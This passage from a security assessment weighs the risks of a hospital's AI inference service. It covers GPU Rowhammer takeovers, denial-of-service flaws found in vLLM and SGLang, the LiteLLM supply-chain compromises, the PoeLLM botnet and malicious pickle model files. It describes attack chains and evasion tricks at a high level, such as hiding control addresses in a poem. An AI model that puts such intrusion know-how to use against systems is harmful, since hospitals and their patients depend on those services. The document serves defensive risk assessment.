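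Lin and colleagues then enabled ECC on their A6000. In the part of the memory they tested, they caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not repair, and one that it repaired wrongly without reporting an error. Each detected error stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. At about one crash an hour, with each recovery taking 18 minutes, the GPU would be out of service roughly 23% of the time.

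They could also take over the host. After detecting an error, the GPU kept running for about ten milliseconds, and 26 of the 94 detected errors could be used for an attack within that time. The one undetected error could also be used, with no time limit. Preparation took about four days, and gaining control of the memory took less than two minutes.

Lin and colleagues tested ECC only on the A6000, because the cloud company that rented them the other three GPUs didn't let them turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) nonetheless states that the takeover worked with ECC on all four models in the study. Lin and colleagues also had the A6000 to themselves during the takeover, so they did not demonstrate it against another user on a busy shared GPU. An attacker who became the host's administrator would still control every service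 there.

### Which protections apply

Another protection is the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a device such as a GPU can use. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, summarised Nvidia's updated guidance in August. Nvidia says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the host takeover, and recommends using it together with ECC.

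That advice is sound, though neither measure is complete. With the IOMMU off, Lin and colleagues could take over the host using detected errors. Turning it on cut the number of usable errors from 27 to one, the only silent error they had found, but they could still take over the host with that error. GPUBreach had already got past the IOMMU on a GPU without ECC, and its researchers argue that kernel drivers trust the GPU too much.

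The type of GPU matters at least as much. Lin and colleagues produced no errors on the GPUs they tested that use HBM, the stacked memory in many data-centre models, or GDDR6X. The Next Web repeats a report that the takeover could still work on the A100, a data-centre GPU. Lin and colleagues argue that the ECC on such a GPU would not stop an attacker who could change three bits in one block. But the A100 uses HBM, in which they changed no bits, so the takeover remains hypothetical there.

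Operators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. No driver update fully removes the weakness. According to OSG, it has no CVE number, so an assessor who searched the CVE catalogue for flaws in the hospital's GPUs would not find it.

All of these attacks require the attacker to run their own program on the GPU. The hospital's doctors can't do this, because they only send questions to a model. An attacker could do it through a flaw in the inference server or a malicious Python package, and then use Rowhammer to break out of the container. The researchers planned to publish their attack code on 15 November 2026, which would reduce the skill needed to break out. They advise operators not to share a physical GPU between customers who don't trust one another.

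### Changing a model after the safety checks

*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, October 2026) presents research by Nvidia and Eclypsium on a different way to corrupt a model in memory. Eclypsium sells protection for hardware and its built-in software. The research assumes an attacker who already controls part of the machine.

Many operators check a model file before loading it, for instance by comparing its digital fingerprint with the one the maker published. Once the model is in memory, a component with enough privileges can change it, and the file on disk will still pass the check. Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" between the file and the running model (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026).

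In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Geller (2026) reports that the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers. An attacker with full control of a server can change almost anything on it, so the findings are less surprising than the headlines suggest. But they do affect how a takeover could harm the hospital. An attacker could leave the service running and alter some of its medical answers, with no crash or missing file to alert the staff. Reloading the model from a checked file would remove the change, but only until the attacker made it again.

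### Whether a mature host makes up for an immature tool

There is a strong case for putting a poorly tested tool on a well-tested host. A firewall or a virtual machine can block attacks that exploit flaws nobody has found, so the hospital doesn't need to first estimate how many there are. Thousands of organisations rely on the same few isolating programs, which have therefore had far more testing than a two-year-old inference server. Even when isolation eventually fails, it gives defenders time. An attacker who had to spend four days preparing a Rowhammer attack might set off an alarm before finishing.

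But the part of a host that serves AI is less mature than the rest. The hospital might choose a Linux system with decades of testing, then add a GPU driver that runs partly in the kernel and a toolkit that gives containers access to the GPU. The container escapes through Nvidia's toolkit happened at this boundary between container and host. A database that doesn't use a GPU doesn't need the toolkit, so the same Linux host can isolate the database better than it can isolate the inference server.

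Isolation also can't protect the data that a tool needs to do its job. The Ollama flaw of May 2026 exposed the server's memory, which held the doctors' conversations. Even if the hospital had run that server in the strongest virtual machine available, anyone who could reach the server could still have read the conversations. The virtual machine would have helped against a flaw that let an attacker run code and move on to other systems.

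A mature host can offset much of the danger that an immature tool poses to its neighbours, but much less of the danger to the tool's own users. Running the Container Toolkit inside a virtual machine with a whole GPU usually protects the neighbours best. An attacker who escaped from the container would then reach only that virtual machine and would need another flaw to get to the host. For the doctors who use the service, it matters more to limit strictly who can connect to it and to keep as few conversations and keys on the server as possible.

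Giving every service its own GPU is expensive, and The Next Web points out that it conflicts with the business of companies that rent out shared GPUs. If the hospital can afford only two GPUs, it should keep anything that runs outsiders' code, such as an agent that installs packages, off the GPU that handles patients' data.

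## Denial of service

Even a strict firewall has to let the doctors' own requests through to the inference server. If an attacker can send requests too, perhaps from an infected office computer, they may be able to take the service away from everyone without reading any data or running any code. There are four main ways to do this:

- flooding the server with more traffic than it or its network can carry
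- crashing it, sometimes with a single unusual request
- sending requests that cost the attacker little but use a great deal of memory or computing time
- slowing other users down by interfering with something that all requests share

Flooding works against almost any online service, and attackers often use hijacked machines for it. The other three depend on how the software works, so unknown flaws matter much more for them. Inference servers are especially prone to the last two.

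### Missing limits

Some of these flaws are very simple. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2021* (2026) describes one in vLLM, first disclosed in August 2025. A single web request could use up the server's memory if it had an extremely large header, the part that carries details such as the content's format. The sender didn't need an account. Apache, a web server that dates from 1995, by default rejects any header line longer than about 8 kilobytes.

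Another flaw let a stranger exhaust a vLLM server's memory with one request, because a request option had no upper limit. Intruder lists every version from 0.1.0 until the fix in 0.19.0 as affected. The server ran out of memory before the request joined the queue, so sharing the queue more fairly would not have helped.

Requiring a login doesn't prevent these attacks either. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* describes a flaw, present from version 0.5.5 until the fix in 0.11.1, that let any user with an account deny service to other users. In a hospital where every doctor has an account, an attacker who stole one doctor's login could deny service to the others.

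Operators have run ordinary web servers under heavy load and attack since the 1990s, and developers have responded by limiting header sizes, request sizes and connection times. Web servers can still have serious denial-of-service flaws. In 2023, attackers used a weakness in HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's protocol, to produce the largest flood of requests Google had seen. But a developer who forgets a basic limit in a mature web server is likely to find out quickly.

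The hospital can put a well-tested web server in front of the inference server to reject oversized headers and limit how many requests each user sends. But the web server can't predict how much work a valid question will require.

### How users share an inference server

A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, each usually a word or part of one. These are unrelated to access tokens. The server processes the whole question first, then produces the answer one token at a time. To avoid repeating earlier calculations, it keeps intermediate results for each token in a part of GPU memory called the KV cache, so a long conversation takes up more memory than a short one.

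Serving one user at a time would waste most of a GPU's capacity, so the server handles many requests together in a batch. With continuous batching, which vLLM and SGLang use, a waiting request can join the batch as soon as another finishes. This makes the service much cheaper to run, but all the users depend on the same memory and scheduling code. The server also can't predict how many resources a request will use, since a ten-word question may need a one-word answer or a very long one.

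Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested how much long answers delay other users. They ran a model on vLLM and made 50% to 75% of the requests hostile, designed to produce extremely long answers. Other users waited only about 3% to 6% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer. A long answer occupies one place in the batch, while short requests keep passing through the others.

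This protection fails when the cache is full. The server then keeps new requests waiting, or interrupts running ones and spends time restoring them. When Wang and colleagues kept the cache full, the average wait for a first token rose from 0.15 to 11 seconds on one model and from 0.13 to 98 seconds on another. They report an increase of 75- to 742-fold, although it was 68-fold on a third model.

The paper also slightly overstates how harmless long answers are. In its main experiment, an older attack that ignored the state of the cache raised the wait on the third model from 0.08 to 13 seconds, more than the paper's own basic method did. Long answers alone can cause delays if there are too many for the available memory. A hospital researcher who submits thousands of long documents at a busy hour might cause the same delays by accident.

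The best defences are a limit on how much of the cache one user can occupy, a firm cap on answer length, and a queue that shares access fairly among users. A limit on requests per account is weaker because an attacker may have several accounts. Extra GPUs also helped. The experiments used vLLM's default settings without these limits on users, so they show what can happen to an unprotected server.

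### The GRIEF study

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a fuzzer that looks for flaws that appear only when requests overlap. GRIEF changes a timed sequence of valid requests, whereas an ordinary fuzzer changes the content of one input. It moves requests closer together or further apart, cancels some, disconnects some users, and joins parts of different sequences. It favours sequences that have already put the server under pressure. It can also repeat a question word for word under different conditions, so that a change in the answer suggests a fault in the server.

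Failures that don't crash the server are harder to recognise, so after each sequence GRIEF checks for timeouts, severe delays, corrupted answers and memory that the server hasn't released. A single odd result could be chance, so GRIEF replays the sequence under controlled conditions. If an answer changes, it finds the first token that differs and checks the probability the model gave the original one. If the two tokens were almost equally likely, GRIEF treats the difference as harmless. It can also track the cache directly, and reports a problem there only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of repeat runs.

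Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, with a small model of half a billion parameters so that the tests would run quickly. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the developers confirmed 10 and two had CVE numbers. Their summary table, however, accounts for only 13:

| Kind of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted cache or answers | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
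| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 5 | 13 | 10 |

The confirmed flaws add up to 10, so the two missing ones must be unconfirmed. Only six of the 13 mainly involve denial of service, and developers had confirmed three of those. An assessor who wants a minimum count for this kind of harm should use three, not 15.

Even some of the CVEs are open to argument. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), about corrupted answers in vLLM, is now tagged "disputed". A third party suggests that vLLM grouped the requests differently, which changed how it rounded numbers and therefore the answer. GRIEF's check for almost equally likely tokens should filter out many such cases, but the wrong answers stayed exactly the same when the researchers changed the text of the interfering request, which would also fit the rounding explanation.

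### A server that runs but serves nobody

The most striking slowdown was in vLLM. Eight clients sent ordinary questions and typically received a first token in 12 milliseconds. Another client then began repeatedly sending one kind of valid request, one at a time. During the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the ordinary requests received a first token, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server didn't crash or report an error, and waiting times returned to normal once the other client stopped.

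Zhao and colleagues report a 1,361-fold increase in waiting time. The ratio of the medians is about 1,550, so they presumably used a different measure. Both figures exclude requests that never received a first token, so the stall is more informative than the ratio. The ratio is also so large partly because the small model normally started answering very quickly. If the hospital's model normally took half a second to start answering, a wait of 18.8 seconds would be a 38-fold increase.

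The interfering requests added CPU work to the single loop that drives the GPU for all users. The operating system kept suspending that loop, and the GPU was idle at times while everyone waited. Buying more GPUs or sharing the queue more fairly might therefore do little here, though either can help when the cache is full.

OSV's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) records a denial-of-service flaw in vLLM 0.19.0, one of the versions in the GRIEF study. It may be the flaw behind the 47-minute stall, but the entry is too brief to be sure. Its severity score is only 5.5, with a "low" effect on availability. If it is the same flaw, that rating seems too low. In early July, more than a month after publication, the entry still listed a proposed fix as awaiting acceptance.

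GRIEF also found a way to crash SGLang after about two minutes of searching. Each request was valid, but a certain combination put the scheduler into a state its developers had assumed was impossible. Replaying the sequence crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds, so automatic restarts would offer little protection against a persistent attacker. The flaw affects a feature for serving several adapted versions of a model, so a hospital that doesn't use that feature would not be exposed.

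Similar flaws reach customers of large suppliers. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a series of requests that could crash vLLM's engine, cutting off every user until somebody restarted it. Red Hat includes vLLM in three of its business AI products and rates the flaw "Important".

### Why ordinary tests missed these flaws

Most tests would not have produced the conditions that cause trouble. Tests of the request interface usually send one request at a time, and tests of a model check the quality of its answers. A load test sends many requests together, but if they all resemble normal use, they may never include the combination that causes trouble.

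Many tools also check mainly for crashes. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 929 bugs in five engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp, and found that about 65% caused crashes. That figure includes failures while installing the software or converting a model. Of the 664 bugs that appeared when the engine was loading or running a model, 363 (55%) caused crashes. A tester who looked only for crashes would have missed the other 301, including 83 that caused hangs or abnormal performance.

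Only 39 of the 929 bugs came from faulty handling of simultaneous work. Such bugs could be rare, but they are also hard for users to diagnose and report. In the SGLang case, the log showed normal responses until the crash, because the failure came some time after the requests that caused it.

GRIEF's quick success suggests that few people had searched these servers this way. Eight hours is a short search, and testing a different model, graphics processor or set of features could expose other flaws.

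### Denial of service in the public record

Dong and colleagues grouped 232 public flaws in AI infrastructure by type and by the part of the software they affected. The largest group that recurred across projects was resource exhaustion in the interfaces of inference servers, with 16 flaws in four projects. This was only 7% of the total, and access-control flaws accounted for another 13. The public record probably understates the number of denial-of-service flaws, since some projects, such as llama.cpp, don't accept them as vulnerabilities.

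Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, found that denial of service was the most common type of flaw in the Python packages used by 52 open language models. The paper's conclusion gives the share as 32.5%, but its table lists 262 of 890 flaws, or 29.4%. Most of the difference may come from 24 flaws, listed in a separate row, in which crafted text makes a search pattern run very slowly. Counting them as denial of service raises the share to 32.1%.

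Both percentages are poor guides to the hospital's server. Three packages (TensorFlow, Django and Ansible) account for 71% of the flaws, and none of them is an inference server like vLLM. Only 47 of the 262 denial-of-service flaws were rated high or critical. When the models' maintainers upgraded packages for security reasons, they seldom did so because of denial of service. Seldom upgrading for this reason is reasonable for research code that only its author runs, but riskier for a service that doctors depend on.

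In the same study, half of the flaws had been in the packages for more than 56 months before anyone disclosed them. None of the AI infrastructure projects started since 2023 is that old yet. If discovery took as long in those projects, more than half of the flaws in their first versions would still be undisclosed, though AI searches have probably shortened that time.

### Few documented outages

Outages publicly traced to such a flaw are hard to find. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue", and Grok's maker blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. None of these explanations mentions an attack or a flaw in an inference server, though "infrastructure issue" could cover many things.

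Microsoft's internal records are more detailed. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, and about 40% of those were timeouts, or roughly a quarter of all incidents. Another Microsoft study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), found that infrastructure was the main cause. The two studies may have covered different services or drawn the line between engine and infrastructure differently.

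These records show that engines fail in production, but not how often an attacker was responsible. Ranganathan and colleagues' list of causes includes resource exhaustion and cache errors but has no category for attacks. An attack that used valid requests would probably appear as a timeout, so the lack of documented attacks is only weak evidence that attacks are rare.

About 96% of the Microsoft incidents affected a single endpoint, so most failures didn't spread. But if a hospital has only one inference server, a failure there could stop the whole service.

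### Costs on services that charge by use

If the hospital's gateway passes questions to a commercial model, an attacker can run up the bill without slowing anyone down. Security specialists call this "denial of wallet". At the example price Wang and colleagues use, $1.50 per million output tokens, a model that writes 100 tokens a second without stopping costs about $13 a day. A hundred such answers at once would cost about $1,300 a day, or about $13,000 on a model priced ten times higher.

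A spending limit caps the hospital's loss, but an attacker can still cut doctors off from the service by using up the limit. Separate limits for each user work better, because an attacker with one stolen account could use up only that account's allowance. If the hospital's system automatically rents more GPUs when demand rises, the hospital needs a limit on those too.

On a commercial service, an attacker has to buy tokens like any other customer, although Wang and colleagues' basic method cost less than a dollar per experiment. An attacker using a stolen hospital account would pay nothing.

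### Estimating downtime

Suppose the hospital wants its service to be available 99.9% of the time. That allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so one stall like the 47-minute one in the GRIEF experiment would exceed the limit. But a monitor that checks only whether the server is running would have recorded no downtime. A better monitor would send a short question every minute and measure how long the first token takes to arrive. Even Microsoft's automatic monitoring detected only about 74% of the incidents in its study.

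Past uptime mainly helps to estimate how often outages happen by accident. If a reliable monitor has recorded no outages in 200 days, the assessor can apply the same rule as for a run of clean tests and conclude, with 95% confidence, that ordinary use causes an outage less than once every 67 days on average. This assumes that the software and its use stay the same. As with those tests, the result is not an upper bound on how often an attacker could cause an outage.

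How long an attack lasts is easier to estimate than how often attacks happen, because the length depends largely on the hospital's own staff. A stall may last until somebody notices it, finds the sender and blocks them. If a rehearsal shows that this takes 20 minutes during the day and six hours at night, the assessor can use those times without knowing which flaw the attacker would exploit. To find the sender quickly, staff need records of how much memory and processor time each user's requests use, because every request may look normal in the log.

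## Malware, stolen credentials and hijacked computing power

Attackers who break into AI systems can take things they can use or sell without the victim's cooperation. A denial-of-service attack on the hospital, by contrast, would earn the attacker nothing unless the hospital paid to make it stop.

Attackers who break into an AI server can use its computing power to mine cryptocurrency, as in the ShadowRay campaigns. They can also steal keys stored there, which are often worth more. With a stolen key to a commercial model, an attacker can send requests at the owner's expense, which security researchers call "LLMjacking". A stolen cloud key may let them rent machines or read stored files. The server can usually connect to databases and other systems that outsiders can't reach, so attackers can use it to get into those too.

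A gateway doesn't need a GPU, so its keys are usually worth more to an attacker than its computing power.

Attackers get in by exploiting a flaw in a running service, by tampering with a package that operators install, or by supplying a model file that runs code when a program loads it. They also use routes unrelated to AI. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes an attacker who guessed the remote login credentials for a cloud environment that hosted LiteLLM, then installed a cryptocurrency miner.

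### Attacks on LiteLLM and MLflow

In a report by Gund and Maniath published in August, Microsoft (2026) describes three compromises of AI systems, one involving LiteLLM. The attackers collected secrets from the running gateway, copied data from its database, installed a miner and set up a way to return. According to Cyber Security News, their first program searched the settings of the container's main process for keys, passwords and database details. They could get these without escaping from the container.

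Microsoft thinks the attackers probably combined two flaws. CVE-2026-42271, a command injection flaw, could let a sender run commands through a LiteLLM feature for testing connections to outside tools. CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in a web framework that LiteLLM uses called Starlette, lets an attacker get past a check on incoming requests. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* explains that an attacker who combines them needs no login.

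CybelAngel's *Top 7 Things to Know About the LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Exploit* says the first flaw was disclosed on 20 April and was being actively exploited 50 days later, which would be 9 June. News of a CISA warning came out that day, so the first attack may have been earlier. The Starlette flaw became public on 26 May. Before then, an attacker would apparently have needed a valid key, but on many gateways this was easy to get around. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reports on a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet, nearly one in ten of which accepted a default master key or required no login.

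Wiz's evidence comes from decoy servers that its researchers watched for 90 days. In one attack, the intruder used the LiteLLM flaw to start a miner, then deleted the miner's files while it kept running in memory. The gateway reported a successful connection test, so a hospital that looked only for suspicious files or failed requests would probably have missed the attack. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) adds that the decoys attracted attempts to steal credentials. Wiz repeats a report by other researchers that links the same pair of flaws to Qilin, a group that locks victims' data and demands payment.

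Attackers more quickly exploited another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42208, which let them insert commands into the gateway's database queries. infosecge reports that the cloud security company Sysdig saw the first attack 36 hours after the public advisory became searchable. The attackers went straight to the table of stored credentials and made little effort to move to other machines.

*MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 20 August that attackers were stealing credentials through a critical flaw in MLflow, an experiment tracker. The flaw, CVE-2026-64849, is a server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make MLflow send requests to internal addresses that outsiders can't reach. On a rented cloud machine, one such address often gives programs temporary keys to the cloud account. An MLflow server that only needs to read one folder should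 therefore not have keys that can delete backups.

### The PoeLLM mining network

PoeLLM is malware that mines cryptocurrency on the servers it infects and uses them to find and attack more. Kapko (2026), in *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet*, reports that it had compromised more than 3,400 servers since April, according to Black Lotus Labs, the security research team of the telecoms company Lumen. Most seemed to be running vulnerable versions of AI tools such as LiteLLM and Ollama, but hundreds ran the PDF converter Gotenberg or the code-hosting program Gitea. The number of AI servers is therefore lower than 3,400, though the published total doesn't show by how much.

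The malware's name comes from a poem on GitHub. It picks four words from fixed places in the poem and uses a built-in list to convert each one to a number. The four numbers form the internet address of the server that controls the malware. When the operator moves to a new server, they change the four words, and every infected machine finds the new address. The poem looks harmless to any person or scanner that doesn't have the malware. Many of the control servers never appeared on the shared lists that defenders use to block dangerous addresses.

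Markovic (2026), in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, reports that the operator posted the first version of the poem on 13 April and began scanning for LiteLLM and Gotenberg in May. Black Lotus Labs found the network in early June while investigating a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a product that controls mobile devices' access to company systems. A hacked Sentry device had contacted an unfamiliar server and then started scanning for other victims. The researchers therefore discovered an attack on AI servers through an investigation of a different product, almost two months after the operator had set up the attack.

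The malware sample that Black Lotus Labs analysed targeted the LiteLLM feature that had the command injection flaw. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* dates LiteLLM's fix to April, while CybelAngel dates it to 8 May. Either way, the fix was available for most of the campaign, and a hospital that installed it promptly would have closed this route even if no one there had heard of PoeLLM.

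### The tampered LiteLLM packages of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two tampered versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python package store PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that the project's build system ran. LiteLLM's developers believe the attacker used credentials stolen through Trivy to upload the packages.

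The malware looked for cloud keys, database passwords, remote-login keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then sent them to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. If it found credentials for a Kubernetes cluster, it tried to read all the cluster's secrets and install a backdoor on every machine. In version 1.82.7 the malware ran only when a program loaded the gateway part of the package, but in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM.

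The attack came to light because of a mistake in the malware. Each copy of Python that it launched started another, which eventually crashed the computer of an engineer at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a plug-in for the coding tool Cursor had installed LiteLLM automatically that day.

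LiteLLM and FutureSearch name the same two versions, but published accounts differ on how long the packages were available and how often people downloaded them. Figures appear in LiteLLM's statement, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

| Account | Time available | Downloads of the tampered versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes | not stated |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
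| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | over 119,000 |

PyPI's account is the most convincing. It puts the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which would be 11:58 UTC. FutureSearch's log shows that at 11:58 it emailed PyPI and downloaded a fresh copy that still contained the malware. PyPI therefore can't have withdrawn the packages at 11:25, the time implied by the 46-minute figure, and the 46,996 downloads cover less than a third of the time the packages were available.

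Trend Micro gives a much larger number, 3.4 million downloads in a day. That must include safe versions, since PyPI says LiteLLM is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week.

The number of victims could be lower or higher than the 119,000 downloads. An automated build system may download the same package many times a day, and version 1.82.7 did nothing on machines that never loaded the gateway. But one download could end up in a container image that an operator runs on hundreds of machines.

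FutureSearch also looked at 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM and found that 88% would have accepted a tampered version. Users of those packages could have installed the malware without knowing that they used LiteLLM.

### Why a test of the code would have missed it

If the hospital had paid for an audit on 23 March that found every flaw in LiteLLM's source code, it would still have had no warning of the attack. The attacker put the malicious code only in the packages on PyPI, not in the project's main source on GitHub, which had no release matching either version. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article from Mozilla.ai, uses the LiteLLM case to warn that a published package may not match the published source.

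A penetration test of the hospital's gateway would also have missed the malware, because testers would have examined the version already running. The weakness was in the project's process for publishing software, which few hospitals have permission to test. Someone could have caught the malware by comparing the package with its source code, or by installing it on an isolated machine and watching what it did, but only after the attacker had uploaded it.

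The hospital can avoid most of the danger by controlling when it accepts new code. A lock file records the exact version of each package and a digital fingerprint of its contents, so an automatic installation can't silently switch to a newer one. LiteLLM's official container image also used fixed package versions, and the March attack didn't affect it. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", which makes the installer ignore any release less than, say, three days old.

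A three-day cooldown would have kept out the tampered packages, but it also delays security fixes, and attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-42208 within 36 hours of its advisory. The hospital needs an exception for security fixes, and somebody has to check that a release described as a security fix is one.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers built a new release system with stronger controls. They also adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that ties uploads to a project's own build process. FutureSearch had argued that this feature would have prevented the March attack. In October, an attacker still gained access and published malware through that build process.

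The attackers got in through LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents propose code changes. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that on 27 May a developer accidentally published the master key to the company's own installation of the tool. The team quickly noticed and removed the file but forgot to cancel the key. The tool also held an unrestricted login token belonging to the owner of all the company's GitHub projects.

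On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the key to get the token. They also stole two engineers' tokens and pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code. A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in the company's office. But in the week of the malicious release, the team had relaxed that rule to publish fixes faster, so the attacker could start the release as one engineer and approve it as another. Wang admits that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

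LiteLLM 1.107.0 went out on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC. The team froze it on PyPI at 13:23 and removed the container images by 14:20. Users of the official images had been safe in March, but this time the images also contained the attacker's code. Singh (2026) reports in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that the malware again ran every time Python started.

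Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models the logins gave access to. If the hospital had installed the package and waited until the next morning to cancel its keys, it would have acted too late.

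An assessment of LiteLLM based only on flaws in its gateway would have missed the agent tool. The developers considered the tool an experiment, but it had enough access to replace the finished product.

### Model files that run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many developers have used it for trained models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and some of them can call functions. This is useful for complicated objects, but it also lets whoever makes the file choose which functions run on the machine that loads it. Loading a stranger's pickle is therefore much like running a stranger's program, and Python's documentation warns users not to do it.

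Safer formats contain no instructions for Python to run. A safetensors file, for example, holds the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them. PyTorch, the most common library for building models, still reads pickle files, but since version 2.6 it has allowed only a limited set of operations by default. This restriction helps, but in earlier versions a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, let an attacker's code run even when users had turned the restriction on.

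Scanners read the instructions in a file without carrying them out, and flag calls to dangerous functions. They miss a harmful file if the function it calls isn't on their list, or if they read the file differently from the program that loads it. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged. Each file was deliberately broken after the harmful part. The scanner stopped with an error, but Python ran the harmful instructions before it reached the break.

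Two missed files show that scanners can fail, but not how often. The number of files a scanner flags doesn't show this either, because it leaves out the files the scanner missed. A researcher could measure the failure rate on a collection of known harmful files, but the result would depend on who built the collection. An attacker can also test a file against a public scanner and change it until it passes. The scanner then has almost no chance of catching that file, however well it does on old examples. The hospital is safer if it refuses pickle files from outside than if it relies on scanning them.

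Developers do run into this problem. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related posts among about 2.2 million discussions of AI projects, then studied 753 of them by hand. Unsafe loading of data was among the most frequent issues. But the study measures what developers talk about, and its definition of security includes accidents as well as attacks.

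A safe file format doesn't protect against a flaw in the program that downloads the file. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026) describes malware that has attacked exposed Ollama servers since mid-November. It offers them a fake model whose file names lead outside Ollama's model folder, so the server saves a mining program elsewhere on the machine. An AI agent wrote the analysis for a small blog, so the details need confirmation. Like PoeLLM, this malware hides its control server's address in a poem, so it may come from the same operator or from somebody who copied the idea.

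### What the incidents say about rates

Mining is easy to notice because it slows the machine, raises the electricity or cloud bill and produces steady traffic to a mining service. According to Tom's Hardware, the main thing PoeLLM's first 900 known victims had in common was contact with one Russian mining service. In an earlier attack on the Ultralytics image-recognition package, developers of other programs raised the alarm after finding miners in their own applications. By contrast, a thief who copies a gateway's keys and leaves may produce only one unusual request.

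Suppose attackers break into 100 AI servers, 40 to mine cryptocurrency and 60 to steal keys. If defenders notice half of the mining and 5% of the theft, they will record 20 cases of mining and three of theft. Mining would then make up 87% of the recorded cases, although it was the aim of only 40% of the break-ins. An assessor who knew the detection rates could correct for this, but can't work them out from the recorded cases alone.

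Trend Micro makes a similar argument about the March packages, but it probably goes too far in saying that without the crash the attackers would still be stealing secrets unnoticed. PyPI received 13 reports about the packages, and outside researchers regularly scan new uploads for malware. Using stolen keys can also expose a thief, as happened with the Amazon logins in October. But the crash clearly shortened the attack, and nobody can tell from this case how long it would have lasted with better-written malware.

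Decoy servers show how often attackers try, but their owners deliberately make them reachable and vulnerable, so a successful attack on one doesn't show how many real servers would have resisted. The attempts also aren't independent, because each server that PoeLLM captures can start attacking others. One growing campaign could double the number of attempts on a decoy without any new attackers. Attackers who choose their victims for valuable data may never target a decoy.

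The record may also overstate the role of known flaws. Microsoft investigated the LiteLLM break-in and could say only that it was consistent with the two published flaws. If an attacker had used an unknown flaw in the same gateway and left similar traces, investigators could easily have blamed the known ones. The many attacks attributed to known flaws are a good reason to install fixes quickly, but they are weak evidence that attackers seldom use unknown ones.

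Counts of victims don't give the hospital a usable rate either. PoeLLM's 3,400 victims included several products besides LiteLLM and built up over about six months, while Shriki's scan counted roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways over a shorter time. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that almost every gateway was compromised.

The hospital's staff can make quiet theft on its systems easier to notice by storing a few fake keys beside the real ones and setting an alarm for any attempt to use them. No legitimate program would have a reason to try the fake keys, so even one attempt would be strong evidence of a break-in, whichever flaw the attacker had used.

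## Turning uncertain flaw counts into an exposure estimate

The hospital's managers have to decide whether to run the AI service even though nobody can count its unknown flaws. An assessor can still estimate roughly how likely an attacker is to break in during the next year. The estimate below uses invented numbers and doesn't describe any real product.

### A worked estimate

The estimate has three inputs:

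- L, the number of flaws per year that an attacker could learn about and use against this installation
- d, the number of days each flaw stays open before staff fix or block it
- a, the chance on each of those days that somebody attacks the server through the flaw

Multiplying the three gives the average number of successful attacks per year. If attacks arrive independently of one another, the chance of at least one is

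1 − e^(−L × d × a).

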